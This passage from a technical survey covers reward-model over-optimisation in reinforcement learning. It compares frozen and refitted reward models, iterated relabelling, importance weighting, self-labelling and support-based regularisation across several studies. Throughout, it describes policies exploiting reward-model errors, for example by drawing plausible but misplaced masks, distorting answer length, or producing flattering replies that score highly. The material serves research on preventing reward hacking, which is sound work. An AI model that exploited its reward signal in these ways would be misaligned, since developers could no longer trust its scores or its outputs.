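Validity scores are much lower for videos than for still images because every frame has to pass. With about 40 frames per video, a network that gets each frame right 97% of the time would pass on only about 30% of videos if its errors were independent.

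With the shape reward alone, 98.4% of the videos had valid shapes, but the policy misplaced the valve in 4.6 of the roughly 35 frames in each heartbeat. That error rate was only slightly better than the unadapted 3D U-Net's and far worse than nnU-Net's. The policy had learned to draw plausible hearts that didn't line up with the scan. Adding the valve reward cut these errors by about three-quarters but slightly lowered shape validity. The valve reward network never changed during adaptation, so the improvement came from better labels, not refitting. Judge and colleagues describe the method as needing no labels from the target collection, but some of the 777 verified masks came from that collection.

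They also trained the policy further on each of the 22 test videos that still broke a rule, one video at a time. They ran four more passes of PPO against the reward networks and kept the version with the best proxy reward in its worst frame. Selecting this way risks the winner's curse, but the average Dice score rose from 94.0% to 94.2%, which means about one point for each of the 22 videos, and the Hausdorff distance fell to 4.7 mm. The reward networks therefore remained useful slightly beyond normal training, although four passes is not much optimisation.

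With a weak KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.001) and a strong entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its predictions uncertain, none of the videos had valid shapes, although the Dice score was still 93.8%. With the same penalty and a much smaller bonus, 75.8% of the videos were valid and the Dice score was 94.2%. The entropy bonus is a more likely cause of the failure than over-optimisation. An uncertain policy can scatter small errors over a mask, which break the shape rules without changing much of its area.

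Those two runs come from a set of smaller experiments on 5,000 videos, all with fixed reward networks. With the standard settings, the fixed networks gave a Dice score of 94.0%, about the same as the full system, but only 88.3% of the videos had valid shapes, compared with 97.7% for the full system. Refitting might explain the difference in validity, but so might the full system's larger dataset and longer training. The fixed networks may also have already learned from the outputs of an adapted policy. Judge and colleagues report no run that changes only whether the reward network is refitted, and none that removes the perturbations.

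## Retraining on newly labelled outputs of the policy

A language model usually gives different replies to the same question, even without added noise, because it picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Developers can therefore follow the same procedure as before, with ordinary sampling in place of perturbation. They draw a batch of outputs from the current policy, obtain true-reward labels for them, refit the reward model and continue training.

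Because the outputs are sampled from the policy, every label goes to an output it can produce. But developers have little control over the radius, meaning how far the samples spread from the policy's typical outputs. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy more predictable, and if it gives nearly the same reply every time, the labels no longer show which changes would raise the reward. A few thousand samples will also usually miss an output that the policy produces once in a million tries.

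The practice goes back to early work on learning from human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. The researchers normally collected these comparisons throughout training, and the agents did worse when they collected them all at the start. On Pong, some of those agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

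Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic repeated the cycle of labelling and retraining for a chatbot. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), they did so because their reward models had little data on high-scoring replies and were unreliable there. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta collected weekly batches of comparisons between replies from its latest chat models, and trained five successive versions of the chat model. Later versions of such systems learn from both more data and newer data, so their improvement doesn't show which helped.

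### Frozen and refitted reward models

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) compares runs that differ only in whether the reward model is refitted, which the heart-scan studies did not do. The policy is a small language model with 105 million parameters that starts from random numbers, refines a whole answer over 64 steps and turns the numbers into text only at the end. One of its tasks is Game24, in which it must combine four given numbers to make 24.

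A program checks each finished answer. This gives the exact true reward but no gradient, so Han and colleagues fit a reward model that predicts from a partial answer whether the finished one will be correct. They train the policy using the reward model's gradient.

Training starts by fitting the reward model to about 16,000 answers from the starting policy. Each round then makes one small policy update, checks 32 new answers and takes two gradient steps on the reward model's final layers. Every tenth round also tests how well the reward model separates correct from incorrect answers among the newest 256. If it does badly, the reward model is trained further before the next policy update.

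The starting policy solved 44.0% of new problems. Accuracy rose to 58.2% and finished at 57.5% when the reward model was refitted, but reached only 49.3% and then fell to 0.5% when it was frozen. On the training problems, the frozen model's average prediction rose from about 3 logits after 250 rounds (a 95% chance of success) to over 80 logits after 1,500 (practically certain success), while the true success rate fell from 78% to zero.

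The frozen model was accurate at first, and its predictions for new answers from the starting policy had a correlation of 0.93 with the outcomes. Han and colleagues report that fitting it to more answers before freezing it didn't prevent the collapse.

Refitting prevented the collapse only when the reward model was good to begin with. Han and colleagues start with a copy of the policy's own network and train it to predict success. When they skipped this training and fitted only the final layers, accuracy peaked at 51.7% and fell to 13.4%, despite regular refitting. When the reward model started from random weights, accuracy never rose above its starting level and ended at 4.1%. Refitting the whole network during the policy's training, instead of only the final layers, worked less well and gave a final accuracy of 49.3%.

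The regular test can also miss problems. On Sudoku puzzles, the refitted reward model still separated correct from incorrect answers almost perfectly, but the policy's accuracy peaked early and then declined. A reward model can rank answers well without having the right slope, which a policy that follows a gradient depends on.

Han and colleagues also measured how far a policy can safely move without refitting the reward model. They moved the starting policy once, in the direction that the original reward model favoured, by different fractions of the distance covered by a full training run. On Game24, moving a quarter or half of the distance raised accuracy by about 4 points, but moving the full distance lowered it by about 1 point, which may be noise. On Countdown, a similar arithmetic task, moving the full distance still raised accuracy by 3.9 points, so the safe distance differs even between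 closely related tasks.

These results may overstate the danger for other kinds of training, because a policy that follows the reward model's gradient can find errors faster than one that only receives scores for its samples. Han and colleagues also report the frozen run on only one task.

### When each label is an experiment

Checking a Game24 answer takes almost no computation, but obtaining one label in LM2LM requires training a language model from scratch. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents LM2LM, in which the policy, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to how developers train small language models, such as a different learning-rate schedule. The true reward is how much a change reduces the small model's prediction error. Lin and colleagues estimate that labelling every proposal in a typical reinforcement-learning run could cost over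 $16 million.

Lin and colleagues use GPT-6-sol as their reward model, with a list of past experiments and results in its prompt. They refit it by adding to the list, without changing the model's weights. The list starts with 100 experiments. At each of three points during 96 training steps, they carry out between 31 and 38 of the proposals from the current policy that the reward model rates highest, and add the results. By the end, they have used 200 real experiments.

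To see whether the additions helped, they trained another policy with the original list throughout and extended both runs to 128 steps. With the original list, the reward model's accuracy at choosing the better of two proposals fell from 72% at step 16 to 37% at step 128, which is worse than guessing. With the growing list, accuracy was still 61% at step 128.

The two policies were making different proposals by then, which could explain part of the gap, so Lin and colleagues scored the same proposals with both lists. At step 96, the reward model was right 46% of the time with the original list and 61% with the updated one. Only the list differed, so this is good evidence that the new labels kept the reward model useful.

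A change to the optimiser settings of NanoChat, one of the families of small models, shows how the correction works. The original list had no experiment on this change, and the reward model predicted that it would help, though it usually did harm. With the original list, the share of NanoChat proposals that included the change rose from about 30% to 79% by step 64. In the run with an updated list, the first update included seven tests of the change, five of which made NanoChat worse. By step 64, the share of proposals with the change had fallen to 8%.

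Taking the highest-rated proposals makes use of the winner's curse. These are the proposals whose value the reward model is most likely to overestimate, and also the ones that training is about to make more common. Lin and colleagues compared this rule with two others, using 200 real experiments each time. The average improvement on new tasks, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, was:

- 17.1 when they added the current policy's highest-rated proposals
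- 14.8 when they chose all 200 experiments before training
- 10.8 when they added random proposals from the current policy.

The last result is surprising, since random proposals from the current policy are also on-policy data. One family of models, OLMo, seems to explain most of it. OLMo supplies 29 of the 60 test cases, and its average improvement was 7.4 with the highest-rated proposals and −6.4 with random ones. That difference is large enough to account for the whole gap. On the other families combined, random selection did about as well as selecting the highest-rated proposals.

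Lin and colleagues trace the OLMo problem to a misleading experiment in the first random batch. A change to the model's attention mechanism happened to improve the one task they tested it on. The reward model then began to score the change highly. The change eventually appeared in 53% of the policy's proposals for new OLMo tasks, where it did harm on average. With so few labels, one unrepresentative result can outweigh the benefit of newer data. Lin and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so the size of the advantage over the fixed list of 200 is also uncertain.

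### What to keep from earlier rounds

After several rounds, developers have several sets of labels, reward models and policies. Wolf and colleagues tested different ways of using them. They followed the gold-model design, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplying the true preferences. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the standard proxy had 70 million.

Each of four rounds consisted of collecting 1,000 comparisons between replies from the latest policy, training a new proxy reward model, and running 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. Most versions were repeated with eight random seeds.

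In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. In the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at that distance for every method of combining labels, as long as the policy restarted from the original reference policy in each round.

The version that used only the newest labels gives the clearest evidence that on-policy data helps. It trained the proxy on 1,000 comparisons in every round. The later proxies, whose comparisons came from a later policy, did much better than the first even though they had no more data.

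Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. All versions required the same 4,000 labelled comparisons, so pooling adds only computation. Drawing 1,000 comparisons from the pool did slightly better than using the newest 1,000, but worse than using the whole pool.

Restarting the policy may help to explain this. In each round, training moves the policy from the reference policy through regions that earlier policies visited, and the newest labels cover only the end of that path. The density-ratio bound quantifies the advantage of pooling. If the pool contains equal shares from k policies, it gives every output at least 1/k of the probability that any one of those policies gives it, so the factor √(1 + χ²) is at most √k for each of them. With four policies in the pool, the mean error on any one policy's outputs is at most twice the root-mean-square error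 on the pool. The bound does not guarantee this for the policy that the next round will produce.

Pooling can still do harm if the reward model is too simple. In the quadratic example, suppose the policy has reached the peak at a = 1 and the developers fit a line to labels spread evenly from 0 to 1.2. The line has a slope of 0.8, but the true slope at the peak is zero, so the policy moves past the peak. Fitting the line only to labels from 0.8 to 1.2 would give the right slope.

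Wolf and colleagues' proxies were neural networks trained on few labels, and for them, more data evidently mattered more. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, so pooling may have less of an advantage for developers who collect many more than 1,000 comparisons per round.

Combining the reward models was less useful than combining the labels. With the standard proxies, averaging the scores or the weights of all the reward models trained so far did no better than using the newest one. With proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score had, by the fourth round, come close to combining the labels. But both methods require running every earlier reward model during training.

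The choice of starting policy mattered a lot. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model was learning from new data. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy becoming less random, which left it little variety to learn from.

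Starting a new round of training partway between the previous policy and that policy's own starting point improved results steadily on average, but didn't rescue the runs that had over-optimised badly. Restarting from the reference policy was the most reliable option, but it discards what the policy had learned and limits how far it can improve.

The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the two distributions were most alike when the policy's outputs resembled the labelled ones, and they diverged again as the outputs became less similar. New labels therefore widened the range in which the reward model was reliable, but that range was still limited.

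More rounds of retraining don't necessarily lead to a stable result. Let D(φ) be the distribution of outputs from a policy trained against a reward model with parameters φ. The reward model is *performatively stable* if φ also minimises the average loss on D(φ), so that refitting it to this policy's outputs leaves it unchanged. Repeated refitting is certain to reach such a point if the loss is well behaved and a small change in φ causes a small enough change in D(φ). Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally doesn't meet the second condition, because a slightly different reward can favour a very different policy. The exponential tilt has the same problem if β is large.

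### A frozen reward model that lasted

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the best counter-example, a method called RFPO. PPO usually trains a *critic*, a network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer, and discards it after training. RFPO keeps the critic and uses it as the reward model for further training, without refitting it.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on maths problems for 800 steps, with a program checking the answers. By the end, the critic had learned from about 563,000 labelled answers. They then froze the critic, went back to the policy from step 700 and trained that policy for at least 300 more steps without labels.

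The policy's average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 40.0% to 41.1%. Training the same policy for 300 steps with the answer checker gave 41.8%. In the two label-free runs that Li and colleagues examined, the critic's chance of scoring a correct answer above an incorrect one did not decline significantly over 310 steps.

Li and colleagues built a safeguard into the reward, which they set up once with 512 labelled answers. The critic tended to score long answers lower than short ones, even when both were correct, so they adjusted its scores for length. They then set the reward to 1 if the adjusted score exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the policy gained nothing by raising an answer's score further once it had passed the threshold.

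Without the threshold, the same frozen critic was easy to exploit. Accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of competition problems, briefly reached 29.2%, compared with a peak of 25.0% when training with the answer checker. It then declined in every run without the threshold, while the answers became much longer or shorter. These peaks come from repeated tests on only 30 problems, so they partly reflect luck, but the decline is the usual pattern of over-optimisation. With neither the threshold nor the length adjustment, the policy shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps.

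The thresholded reward also drifted. At first, the share of training answers that received a reward was at most 1 percentage point above the share that were correct, but after 300 steps it was about 5 points above. Over the same period, the share of correct answers rose by only 1 or 2 points, from about 52%, so most of the increase in rewarded answers did not reflect greater accuracy. Accuracy might have fallen in a longer run.

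### Whether the critic's training explains its success

The critic had trained on answers from policies throughout the first run, up to step 800. The second run began from the policy at step 700, so the critic's training data already included roughly 100,000 answers from policies up to 100 steps further along. The new policy didn't have to follow the same path, but it probably produced similar answers at first. A frozen reward model needs this kind of coverage, but Han and colleagues' frozen model had learned only from the starting policy's answers.

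Other evidence suggests that the critic could rank a policy's answers well without having been trained on them. Li and colleagues saved nine critics from step 100 to step 900 and tested each on answers from ten policies saved over the same range. The critic from step 100 ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 91% of the time on average, even though most of the policies were saved well after it. The critic from step 800 did so 96% of the time. Part of this accuracy comes from recognising which problems are hard. Among answers to the same problem, the figures were 77% and 84%.

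However, the answer checker had supplied the reward for all ten policies, so none of them was rewarded for finding answers that the critic overrated. These tests therefore show how well the critic handles ordinary distribution shift, which is an easier test than exploitation. A direct test of exploitation would freeze the critic from step 100 or 200 and train the policy from step 700 against it. None of the runs in the main comparison does this, because they all use the same starting policy and the same critic.

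Several other features probably helped. The threshold limited how much the policy could gain from an error. Li and colleagues made only one small update per batch of 1,024 answers, and their policy received only the reward, not the gradient available to Han and colleagues' policy. The policy also had little room to improve with this training, since even the answer checker improved it by less than 2 points. A policy with more room to improve would have changed more and tested the critic harder.

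In another version of RFPO, the answer checker supplies the reward for a random half of the answers and the critic supplies it for the rest. Among the answers that the critic scored, rewarded answers then exceeded correct ones by 2.6 points, about half the gap without labels. The critic stayed frozen, so the labels helped by changing what the policy learned, not by correcting the reward model.

### Label costs and the timing of refits

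The four systems used very different numbers of labels. For Wolf and colleagues, the table shows the version that pooled all the labels:

| System | Labels before policy training | Labels during policy training | When it refits | Labels available at each refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, Game24 | 16,000 | 48,000 | after each of 1,500 policy updates | newest 16,384 |
| Wolf and colleagues | 1,000 | 3,000 | three times, 6,000 PPO steps apart | all so far |
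| LM2LM | 100 | 100 | three times in 96 steps | all so far |
| RFPO | 564,000 | none | never | none |

RFPO needs no labels during the final stage only because it has already used more than the other three combined. If each label took an expert one minute, RFPO's labels would take between four and five working years, and Wolf and colleagues' would take less than two weeks. Reusing a critic makes sense if developers have already trained one for another purpose, but training one just to obtain a reward model would be expensive.

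In LM2LM, each real experiment cost about $200 on average and each prediction a few cents, so the reward model could score thousands of proposals for the price of one label. Even so, real experiments made up almost all of the $40,000 that Lin and colleagues spent on labels and predictions.

A fitted reward model also made better use of labels than direct training did in Han and colleagues' experiments. On Game24, a method that used the program's verdicts directly as rewards gained 3.4 points from 76,800 labelled answers, while the method with the refitted reward model gained 14.2 points from about 64,000. A stronger version of the direct method gained about 6 points. The fitted model had the advantage of supplying a gradient, which isn't available for ordinary language models.

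None of these studies varies the time between refits while keeping the total number of labels fixed, so they don't show whether many small refits are better than a few large ones. LM2LM does show what can happen when a correction comes late. When Lin and colleagues picked proposals at random, the first batch happened to leave out the harmful NanoChat change, so they didn't test it until the second batch, after step 40. The change grew to 80% of NanoChat proposals before its share began to fall.

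A refit can also keep old labels and still follow the policy. Han and colleagues refit on the 16,384 most recent answers, which go back 512 rounds, about a third of the run, so most of them come from earlier versions of the policy. This worked because the policy changed slowly and because the regular test used only the newest answers.

Pfrommer and colleagues collect new robot movements only when progress stalls, and they make each batch proportional to the amount of data already collected. This keeps the newest data from becoming an ever smaller share of the pool. If each batch is half the size of the existing pool, the newest data always make up a third of the total. With batches of a fixed size, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the newest share falls to a quarter by the fourth round and a tenth by the tenth. But proportional batches soon require many more labels. Adding half the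 size of the pool each round multiplies the total number of labels by more than seven in five rounds.

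## What can be done without new labels

Developers can't always label the policy's new outputs, because the annotators may have left or each label may cost too much. Developers still have the old labels, the policy's probabilities and as many unlabelled outputs as they want to generate.

Unlabelled outputs contain less information about the true reward than they may seem to. Suppose the developers fitted a reward model to old labels S, trained a policy against it and drew new outputs Y. The true reward h shaped S, S shaped the policy, and the policy produced Y. Anyone who already has S therefore learns nothing more about h from Y:

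I(h; S, Y) = I(h; S),

where I measures how much the listed data reveal about h.

This argument doesn't account for information already in the models. A pretrained language model has learned many human judgements from its training text, and a second reward model may have learned from different people's preferences. A method can add information by using such a model. Otherwise it can only make better use of the old labels or keep the policy away from outputs they don't cover.

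### Reweighting the old labels

*Importance weighting* is a standard statistical correction for distribution shift. It counts each old example more or less heavily, depending on how likely the new distribution is to produce it. Ackermann and colleagues apply it to reward models, on the grounds that a model too simple to fit everywhere should fit best where the policy is now. They minimise the average over the old pairs of

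−w · log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

where

w = [π(chosen|x) · π(rejected|x)] / [π₁(chosen|x) · π₁(rejected|x)].

Here π is the current policy and π₁ is the one that generated the labelled replies. The annotators' choice doesn't affect the weight, because they would judge a given pair the same way whichever policy generated it. With unlimited labels, the weighted loss has the same minimum as the ordinary loss on newly labelled pairs from the current policy.

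In the quadratic example, suppose the policy has moved to outputs between 0.3 and 0.4. Old labels in that range get a weight of 4 and the others get zero. The fitted slope changes from 1.6 to 1.3, which is correct for the middle of the new range, but the fit uses only a quarter of the labels. Once the policy passes 0.4, every label has zero weight and the slope can't be fitted.

With a language model, every old pair keeps some weight, but the weights vary enormously because the ratio is a product over every token (a word or part of one) in both replies. If the current policy is 10% more likely to choose each token in two 50-token summaries, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight.

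N old labels are equivalent to roughly N/(1 + χ²) new ones, where χ² is the divergence between the old and new distributions of pairs. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, when the policy has moved 5 nats, 1 + χ² is about 22,000 for single replies and 485 million for pairs. The 278,496 labelled pairs that Ackermann and colleagues used would then be equivalent to less than one new labelled pair.

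They therefore replace the weight's denominator with a mixture of 90% old policy and 10% current policy, which caps the weight at 10, and then raise the result to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight becomes 1.0023, and a pair that the current policy is a million times less likely to produce than the old policy still gets 0.986. This removes nearly all of the variance, along with nearly all of the correction.

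The method still did well in experiments with a gold model of 8 billion parameters. Ackermann and colleagues trained each policy in stages of 100,000 samples. Between stages, they refitted the reward model to the reweighted pairs and made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. The table gives the share of replies that the gold model preferred to the reference replies in the dataset:

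| Policy and task | Ordinary training | One reweighted refit | Two reweighted refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

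Most of the improvement seems to come from the new KL reference. In a single run of each version on the summaries, ordinary PPO scored 59.6%, moving the reference while keeping the original reward model scored 67.5%, and the full method with one refit scored 68.6%. The last difference is only 1.1 points, and single runs may differ by more than that anyway. When Ackermann and colleagues varied the strength of the weights, the results ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend, which suggests a variation of a few points between runs.

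They used the full weights only in a small test in which each output was a pair of numbers. Ordinary PPO stalled, while the reweighted version came close to the best output in three stages. The conditions suited the method because the reward model had just four hidden units, too few to fit the whole reward surface, and the starting policy's samples were spread over most of that surface, so there were old labels wherever the policy moved.

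### Letting the reward model label its own data

A reward model can also score the policy's new outputs and then learn from its own scores. Suppose it gives reply A one point more than reply B, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 73% chance that A is better. If the developers use 73% as the label, the loss is already at its minimum, so training changes nothing. If they round the label to "A is better", training widens the gap between the two scores, whether or not A is better.

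Self-labelling a single pair either has no effect or reinforces the reward model's existing preference, so any benefit has to come from training on many pairs together. If most of the labels are right and the mistakes are scattered, training strengthens the patterns that the correct labels share, which may overturn some of the mistakes. But it also strengthens consistent errors of the kind that policies exploit, such as overrating long replies, because those errors form patterns too.

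Labels can instead come from agreement among the policy's replies. Ackermann and colleagues tested an existing method of this kind, RLP-SPG, writing their own version because they found no public code. The method draws ten replies to each prompt, uses another language model to group those with the same meaning, and prefers a reply from the largest group to one from any other group. This could add information, since a pretrained policy may repeat a correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. But the method did worse than ordinary training in three of four comparisons. On Qwen's summaries, for example, it scored 72.8% against 80.5%. How often a policy repeats something is probably a poor guide to the quality of a summary.

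*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that combines self-labelling with information from inside the policy. The policy generates four or eight replies to each prompt. The reward model receives each reply along with the policy's *hidden states*, the numbers that its last layer computes while processing the reply. After updating the policy on the scores, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring replies as a preferred and a rejected one and updates the reward model on that pair. It trains only the scoring layer and the part that processes the hidden states, which keeps the extra computation low.

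R2M's second loss term is meant to widen the gaps between scores when all the replies score about the same. But R2M first divides the scores by their standard deviation, so doubling every gap leaves the term unchanged. The term instead favours groups in which one reply stands out from the rest. Removing the term lowered the win rate in one dialogue test from 34.5% to 32.3%.

The comparison below separates the two ingredients. The dialogue column gives win rates corrected for length, with LLaMA3-8B as the policy. Another language model judged the outputs in both columns.

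| Version | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a fixed reward model | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Self-labelling without hidden states | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| Hidden states without training | 25.6% | 51.1% |
| R2M | 35.6% | 81.0% |

Self-labelling alone slightly improved results on dialogue and clearly worsened them on summaries. The drop on summaries may have another cause, because training the reward model further on existing preference pairs lowered the result by almost the same amount, to 66.3%.

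The hidden states seem to help. In a test with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO, Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise of the same mean and variance. The dialogue win rate was 25.4% with noise, 28.4% with a fixed reward model and 34.5% with the real hidden states. The reward model's accuracy on 1,024 labelled test pairs also rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. Its own labels are unlikely to explain this gain, but the policy had learned from human preferences before the experiment, so its hidden states may reflect judgements of quality that the reward model lacked.

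This is information from a second model, and it doesn't necessarily help the reward model to follow the policy. The test pairs came from a public dataset instead of the current policy. The theory in the paper has the same gap. It bounds the reward error by

√(1 − γ) · C + L · Δ,

where γ measures how well the combined hidden states match ideal ones, Δ is the distribution shift, and C and L are constants. An ordinary reward model has the same bound with γ = 0. Better hidden states therefore shrink the first term and leave the term for distribution shift as it was.

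Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring replies can also create false contrasts. In an example from *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the prompt asks for the topic of a passage. The replies "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography" are both correct, but they scored 7.469 and 7.719. Pairing them would teach the reward model to prefer the second wording.

The SAVE method gives the reward model a second output, the *anchor*, which predicts the average score of the policy's replies to a prompt. SAVE treats replies that score above the anchor as good and those below it as bad, then trains the reward model to separate the two groups further. At first it ignores replies within about 1.1 points of the anchor, but this margin shrinks to zero halfway through training. It skips any prompt whose remaining replies all fall on the same side of the anchor. In the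 example, the anchor was 5.375, so both replies counted as good.

The anchor prevents some false contrasts between good replies, but it can't correct a bad reply's high score. If a flattering, useless reply scores 7.5, SAVE treats it as good and pushes its score up. Wang and colleagues prove that training the policy produces useful examples for the reward model under certain conditions, one of which is that the reward model's loss on its own labels rises as its true errors grow. But if a bad reply is the only one above the anchor and scores 5 points above it, it contributes a loss of just 0.007. The condition can therefore fail for confident overestimates, which do the most damage.

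SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 76.7% with one policy and to 77.3% with a stronger one. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring replies left the average almost unchanged. Replacing the learned anchor with the group's actual mean score lowered the average to about 69%, perhaps because some replies in a group always score below its mean, even if all are good.

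These gains are small enough to need caution. Continuing to train on old preference data gave 76.4%. With the weaker policy, the 76.7% is the best result among the SAVE settings that Wang and colleagues compared on the same benchmarks, and the others scored between 76.4% and 76.6%. Keeping the policy frozen gave 76.4% with the weaker policy and 76.5% with the stronger one, so learning from a changing policy added 0.3 and 0.8 points respectively. About two-thirds of the 0.8-point difference comes from a single benchmark, JudgeBench.

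New policies trained with the updated reward model also did slightly better, winning 54.2% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, compared with 51.7% for policies trained with the original. SAVE evidently didn't reinforce errors badly enough to ruin the reward model in 320 steps. These tests don't track the true reward during training, so they can't show whether SAVE delays over-optimisation.

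### Keeping the policy where the labels are

If developers can't improve the reward model, they can limit how the policy uses it. In the quadratic example, a rule that kept the policy between 0 and 0.4 would stop it at 0.4, where the true reward is 0.64. That is safe, but refitting the line to new labels brought the true reward close to its maximum of 1.

The KL penalty, the usual way to limit how far the policy moves, applies in every direction, whether or not the reward model has labels there. Reward models are often trained on replies from many different systems, so the labels may extend far from the policy's own outputs in some directions and hardly at all in others. A penalty strong enough to prevent exploitation where labels are scarce can then block useful changes where there are plenty.

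Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, estimate where the labels are. Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in the replies it learned from. If this output gives a token no probability in its context, they call the token *unsupported*. (Language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, so using this in practice requires a small cut-off.)

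The method, BSPO, uses PPO's critic to predict the final reward for supported tokens, but substitutes the lowest possible value for unsupported ones, so the policy learns to avoid them. The policy can move freely inside the supported region, whereas a KL penalty would still pull it back.

Dai and colleagues tested whether support matters by comparing replies from throughout training with the starting policy's replies to the same prompts. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the replies contained only supported tokens and on 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported replies became more common as training went on, so other changes in the policy may explain part of the difference.

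They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of three sizes. With BSPO, the gold score kept rising at every size and ended higher than with any alternative. Most of the alternatives over-optimised. With KL penalties of various strengths, the gold score kept rising only while the policy stayed close to its starting point, while BSPO avoided over-optimisation even when the policy moved further away.

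BSPO checks tokens one at a time, which is a weak test of coverage. If every token in a 100-token reply has a probability of 1%, each could pass, even though the whole reply has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Dai and colleagues also prove that training improves steadily towards the supported policy with the highest proxy reward. But the reward model still gets about a quarter of supported comparisons wrong, and the policy can exploit those errors without leaving the supported region. Prompts unlike those in the reward data may also have no supported replies.

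Earlier methods tried to detect unreliable scores through disagreement between reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and used either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, an approach known as *pessimism*. Zhang and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation needed by estimating uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model.

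Disagreement between reward models reveals only some errors. In the quadratic example, suppose the developers fit four lines, each to 100 labels at values of a between 0 and 0.4, with random errors of 0.1. At a = 3, the lines predict about 4.8 and typically differ from that by only 0.24, although the true reward is −3. They agree because they all have the same wrong shape. Four parabolas fitted to the same labels would differ by several points, which would warn the developers that the predictions were unreliable. Dai and colleagues included ensembles of four reward models among the alternatives they tested, and attribute the ensembles' failures to this kind of shared overestimate.

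*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) looks for disagreement between a proxy reward and reward models that learned from different data. It trains image generators on narrow proxy rewards, such as whether a program can read the requested text in the picture, and uses two other reward models only as a check. These two models estimate how attractive an image is and how well people would like it. For each image, GARDO calculates the share of the batch it beats on the proxy, minus the average share it beats on the other two models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 30% and 40% on the others gets 0.60. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images with the highest values.

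It also resets the KL reference to the current policy from time to time, and gives extra weight to good images that look unlike the others for the same prompt. These results are from training on text accuracy, for 600 steps unless stated. PickScore and HPSv3 are reward models that were not used in training.

| Version | Text accuracy | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
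| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 |
| GARDO without the diversity weighting | 0.91 | 22.41 | 9.22 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 |
| GARDO, 1,400 steps | 0.96 | 22.31 | 9.51 |

GARDO learned the task about as fast as training without a penalty and kept most of the image quality. The gate may not be the only reason. Without the diversity weighting, HPSv3 fell by half a point. GARDO's penalty is also weaker on average, since a coefficient of 0.04 on a tenth of the images averages 0.004, compared with 0.01 for the version that penalises every image. A run that penalises a random tenth of the images would show whether the choice of images matters, but the table doesn't include one.

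On a second task, which rewards images for containing the right objects in the right places, the trade-off was harder to avoid. GARDO scored higher on the task than the full KL penalty (0.95 against 0.81), but HPSv3 fell to 9.27 with GARDO and rose to 10.17 with the full penalty.

The proxy is a text-reading program and can't detect whether a picture is ugly, so the two extra reward models add information it lacks. The method works only if the extra models don't share the proxy's errors. It would be less useful if the proxy were trained on the same votes as the extra models.

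Moving the reference adds no information at all, yet it seems to explain most of the gain in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment. The quadratic example shows how both can be true. Suppose the reward model is still the line with a slope of 1.6, and the penalty is 2(a − a₀)², where a₀ is the reference. Starting from 0.2, the policy settles at 0.6. If the developers then make 0.6 the new reference, it settles at 1.0, and each further reset moves it another 0.4:

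| Resets | Policy settles at | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 2.2 | −0.44 |

The first reset helps because the original penalty was too strict, but the later ones do harm. The proxy reward rises by the same amount each time, so it doesn't show when to stop. In Ackermann and colleagues' longest run, the win rate was 68.6% after one reset, 71.7% after two, 74.4% after three and 74.9% after four. They could see that the gains had nearly stopped only because they had a gold model to supply the true reward.

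## Errors too rare for the policy's own samples to reveal

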